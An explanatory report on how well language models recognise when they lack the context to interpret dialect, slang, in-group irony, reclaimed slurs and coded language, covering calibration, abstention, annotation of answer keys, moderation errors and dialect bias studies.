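# Whether language models know when they cannot interpret dialect, rap lyrics, in-group irony and coded language

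## What it means to lack the context for a passage

Platforms, schools and private users ask language models to interpret what other people have written, such as whether a post breaks a rule, whether a message is a threat, or what a line in a song means. Many passages cannot be interpreted from their text alone, because their meaning depends on a dialect, a community's habits, or an exchange between two people that the model never saw. The model can still produce a fluent answer. Whether it "knows" that it cannot interpret the passage is a question about its behaviour, which is whether its confidence drops and whether it then holds back, asks for context or hedges.

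Missing context is information that is absent from a passage, unknown to the model, and would change or settle the reading. In an invented example, someone posts, "We're burning that gym down Friday. Nobody walks out." A stranger could easily read this as a plan for arson at a school. A member of the writer's dance crew would know that the crew is competing in the school gym on Friday, that dancers say a crew "burns down" a room when it outdances everyone there, and that the second sentence comes from the song they open with. A few facts that aren't in the post would settle the matter: whether there is a contest on Friday, whether the writer dances, what the post was replying to, and whether the song exists. Outside facts could also support the arson reading, for example if there is no contest and the school expelled the writer last week.

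People made this mistake long before language models did. KALW's *Lost In Translation* (2012) relayed a Daily Mail story about two British travellers whom US authorities turned away after finding two tweets. Leigh Van Bryan had written about going to "destroy America" and about digging up Marilyn Monroe. He told the newspaper that "destroy" meant partying hard and that the Monroe line came from the television show *Family Guy*. So the officials didn't know the slang meaning of "destroy" or the source of the Monroe joke.

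### Speech that outsiders misread

A dialect is the variety of a language that a regional or social community speaks, with its own sounds, words and grammar. African American English (AAE), which some writers call AAVE or African American Language, is the dialect that many African Americans speak. In AAE, "she be working" means that she works regularly. A speaker who means that she is working at this moment would say "she working". AAE speakers therefore hear "she be working right now" as a grammatical mistake.

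Such sentences follow the rules of AAE, which differ from those of standard English, but people often mistake them for standard English with errors. Here, the rules of AAE mark a distinction that standard English generally needs an extra word, such as "usually", to express. Standard English is itself one dialect among others, the one that schools and publishers happened to adopt. A model that treats "be" as a mistake for "is" will misread the sentence as saying that the woman is at work now.

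A sociolect is the way a social group speaks, such as queer slang or the slang of one generation. When younger English speakers write "she ate" under a video of a singer, they are praising the performance. In-group irony, by contrast, may use only ordinary words. The in-group is the members of a community, and the out-group is everyone else. An ironic writer relies on in-group readers to see that he or she does not mean it. For example, one vegetarian writes to another, "Pray for us, we are too weak to lift a fork," mocking what meat-eaters say about vegetarians. Reclaimed slurs also depend on membership, because members of a group use without contempt a word that outsiders have aimed at them.

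In coded language, the writer chooses wording so that insiders take a meaning that outsiders miss. The number 88 in a username may be a birth year, but neo-Nazis use it to mean "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Wording that has an innocent public meaning and a second, often hostile one for a narrower audience is called a dog whistle.

### Three causes of uncertainty

A model may not know a form, meaning a word or grammatical pattern. For example, its training text may never have included "burn down" as dancers' praise. Text from the community, a good slang dictionary or a speaker who can explain the form would supply the missing knowledge. But a model that doesn't know a form may not show doubt. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) separates "world ambiguity", the range of correct answers that a question admits, from "model ambiguity",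 the part of that range that a particular model knows and can give. Its example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, but a model that has learned only about the later film can give only one answer. In the paper's tests on a collection of ambiguous questions, larger models could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of the full number. Similarly, a model that knows only the arson sense of "burn down" has only one reading of the gym post, and it may well report high confidence in that reading.

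Adding knowledge one community at a time will also leave gaps, because no training set will cover every culture. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, point out that any combination of region, age, religion and interest can form a culture, that most of these cultures are small, and that all of them change. They would rather have models detect that a pattern is unfamiliar, ask for clarification when an expression may mean more than it seems to, and learn the new pattern quickly. Their position paper argues for this goal from a thought experiment and does not establish how close any model comes to it.

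Sometimes the model knows every word in a passage but not the situation: who is speaking to whom, where, and in reply to what. A model that knows dancers' slang can find two readings of the gym post but still can't tell which one is meant. Reclaimed slurs are perhaps the clearest case. Chance and Chang (2026) observe in *Policy Over Purpose* that the same term can express pride within a group or attack that group. To tell which is meant, the model needs to know something about the speaker as well as the word. It should ask someone who might have the answer. A moderation system often cannot ask the writer, but it can retrieve the rest of the thread or pass the post to a person who can find out.

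Sometimes the speaker leaves the meaning open on purpose. A politician picks a phrase because it is deniable, or a songwriter builds a line on a pun. The dancer may have meant the gym post as a joke and also wanted a rival to feel slightly uneasy. In these cases, more facts narrow the possible readings but don't reduce them to one, and a speaker who is asked may admit only the innocent meaning. The model should report that several readings are valid, with some indication of who would take which. If it picks the more likely reading and gives it a confidence of 0.95, it wrongly describes the passage as having a single meaning.

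These remedies are not interchangeable. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,832 real search questions, more than half of them ambiguous, and then replaced each ambiguous question with a version that spelled out what the user wanted. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the strongest of the six, but only from 33.1% to 33.7% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which mostly lacked the facts needed to answer. Similarly, a model that does not know what dancers mean by "burning down" a room may not be helped by learning that the writer is a dancer.

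By default, the six models seldom asked for clarification or declined to answer. Part of the problem seems to be that models don't always act on ambiguity they can recognise. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous query when asked to judge it, but rarely ask a clarifying question when given the same kind of query in ordinary use. Supplying retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the query was ambiguous. Both studies used factual questions, not slang or irony, and the six models Baan and colleagues tested are well behind the best of late 2026. Still, the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is a reason to test separately whether a model's confidence falls when context is missing and whether its behaviour changes when its confidence falls.

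### Confidence, calibration, discrimination and abstention

Confidence is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer is right. A model may state it when asked, or a researcher may compute it from the model's output. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about eighty of a hundred readings given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct.

Accuracy is separate from calibration. A model that interprets 100 posts, gets 95 right and assigns each interpretation a confidence of 0.6 is accurate but badly calibrated, because its confidence is too low. If another model gets 50 right and assigns each a confidence of 0.5, its calibration is perfect, even though on yes-or-no questions it does no better than chance. Overconfidence is the more familiar fault, and *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers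 and Peters, 2025) describes it as common to people and language models.

Confidence can also be well calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to trust. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) compares two imaginary models. Model A always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right only 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its confidence averages 88%, so it is overconfident, but a user can still tell its right answers from its wrong ones by their confidence, which is impossible with Model A. This ability to rank right answers above wrong ones by confidence is called discrimination, or metacognitive sensitivity among psychologists and some AI researchers. The usual score for it, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer received higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 is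 pure luck. Steyvers and Peters give 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on multiple-choice questions.

Discrimination can be perfect even when calibration is very poor. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who assigns 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. These scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one, but anyone who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), engineers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, whereas improving discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training.

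Calibration averaged over a whole dataset can hide overconfidence on dialect and slang, which is the failure that matters most here. Imagine a model that reports 0.9 confidence on each of 1,000 posts, 900 in standard English and 100 in AAE. It reads 828 of the standard English posts and 72 of the AAE posts correctly. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but on the AAE posts it is right only 72% of the time. Good calibration on one subject also may not carry over to another. A model with well-calibrated confidence about capital cities may give useless confidence scores for drill lyrics. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that both calibration and discrimination vary across tasks, subject areas and models.

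Abstention is how a model acts, or should act, when its confidence is low. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines it as refusing to answer but treats it as a spectrum, on which a model may also express uncertainty, add a cautious disclaimer or set out several perspectives without choosing. In this report, the term also covers asking for context and handing the case to a person. Wen and colleagues distinguish queries that are ambiguous or incomplete from cases where the model is unsure of its answer, and they want the system to abstain in both. For the gym post, this distinction determines whether the model should say "I don't know this expression", which invites an explanation, or "I can't tell without knowing who wrote this", which invites a fact about the writer.

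### Innocent speech flagged, hostile speech missed

A system that misreads speech can do harm by flagging innocent messages or by letting hostile ones through. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found both errors in AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the streaming platform Twitch. They tested it on more than 107,000 comments. On some datasets, up to 94% of the hateful messages got past the filter, but when the researchers added slurs to such messages, it removed every one. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. The filter was evidently reacting to individual words, which are a poor guide to whether a message is hateful.

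Making such a system stricter or more lenient mostly trades one harm for the other. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of tweets in several languages, concludes that full automation would either remove a great deal of harmless content or miss a substantial share of the hate. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group.

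Instructions to the model can run into the same trade-off. Chance and Chang tested ShieldGemma, a Google model that estimates the probability that a text breaks a written policy, after adding a statement to the policy that reclaimed slurs are not violations. The average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma then recognised more of the reclaimed uses, but Chance and Chang attribute this to a general loosening rather than a better reading of the posts, and warn that it raises the risk of missing real abuse. Only a better ability to tell the two uses apart reduces both wrongly flagged posts and missed abuse. Abstention partly helps, since a person can review the doubtful cases, but that person needs the context too.

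These errors lead platforms to remove some people's posts and leave other people exposed to abuse. They can also lead to arrests. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She answered with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle, a program that monitors pupils' accounts, flagged the joke without the context of the earlier teasing, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says that they strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended. People, not the software, decided to arrest her. In 2026 Snapchat's automated system sent a student teacher's private group chat to the FBI, according to *Snapchat AI Sent a Private Chat to the FBI* (IBTimes UK, 2026).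 Deputies arrested the 22-year-old at an Illinois elementary school less than an hour later. The authorities afterwards found no credible threat.

These errors also affect people in distress. "Unalive", a euphemism for suicide that spread as a way to avoid platform filters, can appear in a joke about an embarrassing day or in a plea for help. Lurye writes that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. An attorney quoted in the article says many children remember such hospitalisations as traumatic. School officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two-thirds of some 1,200 alerts to be nonissues, including more than 200 set off by homework. They also say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a system that flagged no doubtful messages might have missed some of those.

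## Settling what a passage means, and who can say

School officials in Lawrence could call most of their alerts nonissues only because someone had decided what each message meant. Testing a model's confidence requires the same kind of decision, recorded in an answer key that gives the right reading of every passage. Without that key, nobody can tell whether a confidence of 0.9 was too high.

A bad answer key can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a model reads AAE well but the people who wrote the key do not. When the model recognizes a joke that they took seriously, it is marked wrong, and its justified confidence looks like overconfidence. A second model that makes the same mistakes as the key's writers gets a perfect score.

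Researchers usually make an answer key by asking annotators to read each passage and choose a label for it. Annotators from outside a community sometimes know when they don't understand its language. For *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), a benchmark of toxic language, two annotators labeled tweets without written criteria and rated their confidence at 2 and 3 out of 5. One of them found much of the African American English (AAE) hard to understand. With written criteria and five hours of training, the two ratings were 4.5 and 4. But one annotator explained that it no longer mattered whether AAE speakers used a phrase differently, as long as some people would see it as aggressive. For that annotator, at least, the criteria had raised confidence by removing the need to understand the tweets.

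### Two local experts and two students

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, measured how much insiders and trained outsiders differ in labeling tweets. They used 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users in the network around Gakirah Barnes, a Chicago teenager who called herself a gang member and died in 2014 at 17. The researchers wanted to train a system to detect aggression and grief among young people with gang ties, so they needed labels for aggression, loss and substance use.

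Two of the annotators were local experts whom a violence-prevention organisation in Chicago had chosen for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. Both were African American, one a man in his early twenties from the community and the other an outreach worker in her late twenties. The researchers gave them no definitions of the labels, because they wanted the experts' own understanding of aggression and loss. The other two annotators were social work students, one African American and one white, who had worked with young people of colour. Their five-stage training included a week of watching twenty of the users' accounts and a practice set of 100 posts.

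The table gives the rank correlation between the labels of each pair, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student against student | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Expert against expert | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Students against experts | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The trained outsiders could recognise grief about as well as anyone, but they had trouble identifying aggression, which is also the label that could lead to a police visit.

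A simple count of agreement would have hidden this by making the students look more reliable than the experts. The students gave conflicting labels for aggression on only 5.7% of the tweets, against 13.4% for the experts, but mainly because they rarely marked anything as aggressive. The two students did so for 2.9% and 4.8% of tweets, and the two experts for 13.4% and 20.3%. These rates imply that both students marked the same tweet as aggressive only about 19 times in the whole collection, while both experts did so about 190 times. In 95% of the conflicts between the two groups, the experts had marked aggression and the students had not. If the experts were right, the students missed roughly three-quarters of the aggressive tweets.

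The researchers then interviewed the experts about 60 of the tweets. The experts had recognised places, such as a house with a queue outside that both took to be a place for selling drugs. They had also recognised the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had all been killed. One expert identified a handmade card as the kind that prisoners send home, and so labelled the tweet as loss. Both also knew that "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows loyalty to the gang, while "throwing it down" is an insult.

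The two groups disagreed about aggression on roughly 42% of the 572 tweets with hand signs, compared with 19% of tweets overall. But a hand sign did not significantly affect whether students marked a tweet as aggressive. Students could have agreed with one another and still been wrong, and Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-expert annotators would probably not have revealed what the signs meant.

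Local knowledge also prevented some false alarms. When only one group labeled a tweet showing a joint as substance use, it was nearly always the students. Students also had trouble with "asl", which these users wrote for "as hell".

In interviews, the experts admitted that they had sometimes chosen the wrong label by accident, perhaps because they worked quickly. The two groups differed in method as well as knowledge. The experts followed their instincts and their own idea of aggression, while the students followed a slow procedure that made them consider alternative meanings. The 0.38 comes from two people in each group, so it cannot be used to separate these causes. The evidence about hand signs is stronger because the researchers could name the fact that the students did not know.

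### How to read a post in context

*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes the students' procedure, which is called Contextual Analysis of Social Media. The annotator first writes down a baseline interpretation from the post alone, to expose any assumptions. Next, the annotator goes through the words, emojis and hashtags and looks up the unfamiliar ones. The annotator then studies the author, the author's network, any offline event the post refers to, how far the post has spread and how others have replied to it. Finally, the annotator compares the baseline with the new interpretation and explains which context supports the change. Two annotators do this for every tweet. If they disagree, a local expert or an experienced member of the research team decides.

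The written baseline is especially useful for testing a model. If the annotator's reading changes between the first step and the last, the record shows that the post lacked context and which fact changed the reading. A tester can then give a model the post alone, add that fact, and see whether the model's confidence changes as it should.

In this earlier study the experts were two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs and recently finished a violence-prevention programme. They began by interpreting 185 tweets. At first they did not think of their knowledge as expertise, and they left out vital details that they assumed everyone knew. The researchers solved this by having them annotate alongside people who knew nothing about gangs, whose confusion showed the young men what they needed to explain.

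The experts' explanations covered language, emojis, song lyrics, gestures, people, landmarks and relations between gangs. In one tweet, the writer seemed to deny having killed someone's friend. The experts recognised the words as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk, and without that knowledge the team would have labelled the tweet as aggression. They also corrected the opposite error, in a tweet that looked harmless to outsiders because its writer seemed only to be smoking marijuana. The writer had named the marijuana after a rival whom the writer had allegedly killed, as a way of insulting the dead man's gang.

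The two men sometimes interpreted posts differently because their experiences differed. Frey and colleagues accepted these disagreements and concluded that a post may not have one right meaning. They also warned that two experts cannot represent a whole community, and that what holds in one neighbourhood may not hold in the next.

### Three kinds of answer key

The most common answer key is a majority label, the answer most annotators chose, whether or not they were insiders. A second option is to use only the insiders' label. A third is to keep the full spread of labels, so that the key for a passage might be "70% joke, 30% insult".

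The argument for using insiders' labels is that outsiders make errors that are hard to correct afterwards. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected three insider and three outsider judgements of toxicity for each of 6,822 posts that mention one of eight groups. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asians. No single adjustment to the outsiders' scores would fix both errors, and the researchers treated the insiders' label as correct. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since two panels of three insiders would also sometimes disagree. The posts also came from a collection of machine-written text, which may not resemble real posts.

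The gap between insiders and outsiders is much smaller when anyone can understand the passage. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026) asked 321 people to judge whether the people who wrote 1,198 Reddit posts were in distress. The posts came from six communities, including veterans, fathers and non-binary people. Insiders matched the community's label 82.3% of the time and outsiders 80.5%. But most of these posts had been filtered to favour obvious signs of distress. Among posts drawn at random, non-binary insiders had about three times the outsiders' odds of matching the community's label.

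Insiders who had never used the forum but browsed it for five to ten minutes first did almost as well as regular users (82.1% against 82.6%). The insiders knew which forum each post came from and the outsiders did not, which may explain part of the insiders' small advantage. It seems sensible to use insiders' scarce time on passages that depend on local knowledge, and to give every annotator basic facts about each passage's source.

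Neither a majority label nor an insiders' label records disagreement, which is a problem when testing a model's confidence. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, demonstrated this with an imaginary perfect model. They used a set of sentence pairs, each with 100 human judgements of whether the second sentence follows from the first. The perfect model knows exactly how the 100 people split on every pair. Its top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is below 100% wherever people disagree. The usual calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25 for this model and 0.14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary language model from 2019, so the perfect model appeared worse calibrated.

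Rescaling RoBERTa's confidence reduced its calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from the spread of human answers only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that a model with high confidence on an item on which people split evenly is not calibrated in any meaningful sense, even if its answer matches the majority.

### Six insiders who split four to two

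Suppose we ask six dancers from the writer's scene whether the earlier gym post ("We're burning that gym down Friday. Nobody walks out.") is a threat to the rival crew. Four say no and two say yes. We then ask six outsiders the same question, and five say yes.

The twelve people vote seven to five for "threat", so that is the majority label. If it is used as the answer key, a model scores best by answering "threat" with a confidence close to 1, and the reading that most dancers share counts as a mistake.

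The insiders' label is "no threat". A model should now give that answer, but again with a confidence close to 1, because the key doesn't record that two dancers disagreed. If insiders split four to two on each of a hundred posts, a model that always gives their majority answer with a confidence of 0.67 is scored as right every time, so it looks underconfident by 33 percentage points. Adding annotators makes this worse. If two-thirds of all dancers see no threat, a random panel of six will have a "no threat" majority 68% of the time, a tie 22% of the time and a "threat" majority 10% of the time. With a panel of 101, a "no threat" majority is almost certain, even though a third of all dancers still see a threat.

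If the target is the full spread of human answers, a good model gives 0.67 to "no threat" and 0.33 to "threat". Baan and colleagues score a model's answer by adding the absolute differences between its probabilities and the human shares, then halving the total. A model that gives 0.95 to "no threat" is off by 0.28, and one that gives 0.70 is off by 0.03.

That score is more precise than six votes can justify. If dancers as a whole were evenly divided, panels of six would still split four to two, one way or the other, 47% of the time. A tester therefore shouldn't use this one post to rank a model that outputs 0.67 above one that outputs 0.60. Such differences are meaningful only when averaged over many posts.

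The spread also shows how a dancer would take the post, which may differ from what the writer meant. If four out of six people agree, they don't necessarily have a two-thirds chance of being right about the writer's meaning. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that vote shares count as calibrated only if they match how often each answer turns out to be correct. Suppose researchers could ask the writers of a hundred such posts, and the four-person majority proved right about 90 of them. A good model would then give 0.9 to "the writer meant no threat" and 0.67 to "a dancer would see no threat". The test question therefore has to specify whether it is about the writer's intent or a dancer's reading.

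*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where people are genuinely uncertain, the spread of labels is the ground truth, not noise to remove. That seems right for a deliberate pun or a deniable insult, but it would be wrong for the Lil Durk tweet. If only one of six insiders knows the song, 83% of the labels will be "aggression", and the one that differs will be correct. So the annotators should pool the facts they know and then vote again. Any disagreement that remains belongs in the answer key. If the disagreement disappears, it came only from missing context, and the label that the facts support should replace it. For most passages in a test of dialect, irony or coded language, the best key is therefore the spread of insiders' labels in this second vote. A majority of the general public is the right key only when the question is how the general public would react.

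### Insiders who disagree or have a stake

There may be no single "insiders' reading" of a passage. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues found strong evidence of this in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). They asked Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women to judge 100 posts containing a slur that members of their own group have reclaimed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, no question scored above 0.33. Agreement was highest on whether the slur was derogatory and very low on what kind of reclamation it expressed. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader took this as a reference to Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, and another took it as nonsense. Each slur had only six to nine readers, all from networks for people who work in AI, but a more varied group would probably not have agreed more.

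These results count against treating one insider's label, or a bare majority of insiders' labels, as the truth, but they don't support going back to outsiders. Like a model, the insiders lacked information such as who wrote the post and to whom. When that information is missing, their disagreement is a fair measure of how uncertain a reader should be. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) are similarly cautious about their labels in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*. Only African American speakers of AAE labelled the emotions in tweets that were dense with AAE, but the researchers call the labels "silver" instead of the usual "gold" because three people cannot speak for a whole group.

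Insiders' interests may also affect their judgments. Patton and colleagues suggest that their local experts marked more tweets as aggressive in order to keep their community safe. A missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, whereas for a student it was a minor inconvenience. This weakens the claim that the students missed three-quarters of the aggression, because some of the difference between the two groups' labels may come from how cautious each group wanted to be.

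But replacing insiders with outsiders would only exchange one set of leanings for another. The same researchers suspect that the students played down aggression to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews earlier findings that annotators with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, and that annotators became less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect.

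A better remedy is to ask annotators first what a hand sign means and to whom, and only then whether the post is aggressive enough to act on. Interests should affect the judgment about aggression more than the judgment about meaning, and a test of interpretation needs only the latter. Chance and colleagues similarly asked each annotator whether to report a post if its author belonged to the group, and again if the author did not.

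Insiders are the wrong annotators when they have a reason to deny what they mean. Neo-Nazis know best what 88 stands for, but they can't be relied on to admit it. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremists' in-group language, instead used specialists with years of experience of these groups to label its data. It acknowledges that having only one annotator for each dataset is a weakness, and that a specialist may lean towards recent usage.

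Sharing an identity with speakers also does not guarantee knowledge of their local language. One of the two students in Chicago was African American, and she still needed training in the neighbourhoods' language. Annotators of queer slang should be queer people who use it, and annotators of Gen Alpha slang should be young enough to use it themselves.

### How many annotators, and on what terms

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on smaller samples drawn from 100 human judgements per item, using the same kind of sentence pairs as Baan and colleagues. About 10 annotators per item were enough for most of the gain in matching the spread of human judgements, but learning which items people dispute took 20 to 50. Most language benchmarks have three to five annotators per item. The numbers may differ for slang or lyrics,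 but learning which items people dispute is close to what a confidence test requires, since a model's confidence should be lowest on the passages that divide people most.

Few researchers will find twenty people who know one Chicago neighbourhood. They can instead give every passage to a handful of insiders and use larger panels only for the disputed ones. They should also publish the raw counts, so that readers don't treat four votes out of six as a precise 67%.

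Language models cannot replace missing human annotators. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) cites a comparison in which models reliably found the most common emotion label but did not reproduce the pattern of human disagreement. Models may still help to decide which passages an expert should see. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) has several models label each item and uses their disagreement to direct experts' time. However, models with the same gap in their training may all agree on the wrong reading. Patton and colleagues instead trained a simple program to predict, from what was in the pictures, where students and experts would disagree. After only 50 tweets, it did much better than chance. This method directly targets what outsiders miss, but it needs some expert labels first.

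Pay has varied widely. Aquilina and colleagues paid $10 an hour. Chance and colleagues gave each annotator a $45 gift card for the task and $15 for an interview. Columbia University formally hired the young men in the study by Frey and colleagues and gave them tablet computers, which seems the fairest arrangement when researchers are buying knowledge they lack. Some recruits are also likely to drop out. Of the 54 people who answered Chance and colleagues' first survey, 21 completed the work.

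The work can be distressing, and it may be dangerous for some annotators. Chance and colleagues gave annotators about two weeks, encouraged breaks and let them withdraw at any point. A former gang member who explains gang posts takes a risk if others see it as informing. Frey and colleagues altered the tweets they published so that nobody could search for them, and shared their data and methods with violence-prevention groups but not with the police. Annotators' names deserve at least as much protection as those of the people who wrote the posts.

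Annotators should label passages alone first and discuss them afterwards, and researchers should keep both sets of labels. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), people labelling anti-autistic language changed their views about the labels after group discussion, which helped them notice their own biases. Discussion can also lead people to follow the most confident speaker, and keeping the first labels makes that visible. Researchers should also record what each annotator saw. In *ConStance*, Joseph, Friedland and colleagues (2017) warn that the information researchers choose to show annotators can affect labels for sarcasm and political stance, and that researchers rarely test the effect of this choice.

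### When "cannot tell" is the right label

If the form offers only "threat" and "no threat", an annotator who can't decide has to guess, and the guess later looks like an opinion. Chance and colleagues encouraged annotators to answer if they could and otherwise leave the question blank. For the b-word, annotators left nearly 12% of the answers blank. Sometimes this was because the word referred to an actual dog, and one annotator did not want to judge posts that also contained slurs against other groups. A researcher cannot tell from a blank alone whether the annotator had a reason like these or was unsure of the meaning.

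A better form would offer three more answers: "I don't know this expression", "I would need to know something that isn't here" and "it means both". The first means the annotator lacks the knowledge to interpret the item, so the researchers should pass it to someone else. The third should be included in the answer key as a valid reading, and a model that gives it should get full marks.

"Cannot tell" is the right label when most insiders choose the second answer and can name the missing fact. If five of the six dancers say they would need to know whether there is a contest on Friday, the key for the post alone should be "cannot tell", and the model should ask about Friday. Once the tester adds the date of the contest, the key changes to "no threat", and a model that still says it cannot tell is too cautious.

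## Testing whether models understand dialect

A tester with an answer key can check whether a model interprets a dialect as well as standard English. The usual method is a paired test, in which the tester gives the model the same content in standard English and in the dialect, and attributes any difference in its answers to the dialect. This works only if both versions mean the same thing, which is hard to ensure.

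Habitual "be", as in "she be working", makes a good test item because misreading it leads to a factual error. *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English* (Porwal, Rozet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I be in my office by 7:30", which means "I am usually in my office by 7:30". Suppose someone stole money from a workplace at eight o'clock on a Tuesday, and a witness says of the manager, "He be in his office by 7:30." An investigator asks a model whether this statement places the manager in his office that Tuesday. The right answer is no, because the witness has only described the manager's routine. A model that reads "be" as a mistaken "was" will answer yes and wrongly give the manager an alibi.

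| What the witness says | Right answer | Answer from a model that takes "be" for "was" |
|---|---|---|
| He be in his office by 7:30. (AAE) | No | Yes |
| He is usually in his office by 7:30. (same meaning) | No | No |
| He was in his office by 7:30. (different meaning) | Yes | Yes |

The tester includes the sentence with "was" to check that the model doesn't answer no every time. The tester can also ask for a confidence with each answer. Suppose the model gives 0.95 for its answer on the "usually" sentence. If it then gives 0.55 for its wrong "yes", it has shown at least some doubt. If it gives 0.95 again, the tester has no warning that the answer is wrong.

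One question proves little, because a model may answer it differently when asked again. Testers therefore use hundreds of question pairs, and they should count changes in both directions. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in standard English and 70 in AAE, it may have missed ten only in AAE, or it may have missed eighteen only in AAE and eight only in standard English. Asking the standard English questions a second time shows how many answers change even when the wording stays the same.

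Models have had trouble even recognising habitual "be". Porwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B sentences from interviews with AAE speakers and asked whether the "be" in each one was habitual. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini identified 65% of the habitual uses and Llama identified 4%. A few worked examples raised these figures to 86% and 73%. But Llama's accuracy on the other sentences fell from 88% to 39%, so its improvement came partly from answering "habitual" more often. The models also tended to report the feature they were asked about when a sentence contained some other nonstandard form, such as "ain't", so they may have been responding to nonstandard English in general. Still, this task tests grammatical labelling, and a model could understand the sentence about the office without being able to label its verb.

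### Three failures that look alike

When a model does worse on the dialect version, the tester still has to find out why. The model may not understand the dialect. It may understand the words but rate the writer less favorably. Or it may treat the dialect itself as a sign of hostility and flag a friendly message as abuse. All three problems can lead a moderation system to mishandle the same post, but they need different fixes.

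Researchers first documented the problem in models that detect hostile language. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that annotators of several widely used sets of tweets tended to mislabel African American English as toxic. Models trained on those labels repeated the mistake and were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive.

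*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) examines how language models judge speakers by their dialect. The researchers adapted the matched guise, a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in different dialects and say what they think of the speakers. They gave models texts in AAE and in standard English, without mentioning race, and looked at which traits the models linked to the writers. The models linked AAE with more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty". *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this work, reports that neither larger models nor training on human feedback removed the prejudice.

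A model's confidence is most useful for revealing a failure to understand, since a model can report low confidence when it is unsure what "be" means. Confidence can also help reveal when a model wrongly labels dialect as hostile, if the model is somewhat unsure of the label. It is nearly useless for judgments of the speaker, because no answer key records how intelligent the writer of a tweet is. There is therefore no accuracy to compare the confidence with, and a prejudiced model may be fully confident.

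The tester should ask the model what a passage means before asking whether it breaks a rule, just as they should with human annotators. If the model explains an AAE post correctly and still flags it, teaching it more AAE grammar probably won't help.

### Wrong answers to questions in dialect

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to convert 2,850 exam questions and 1,333 logic questions into African American English (AAE). They then tested seven models on both versions, the strongest being GPT-4 Turbo. Every model did worse on the AAE versions in every group of subjects.

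| Questions | GPT-4 Turbo, standard English | GPT-4 Turbo, AAE | Average drop, seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.3 points |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11.0 points |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10.3 points |
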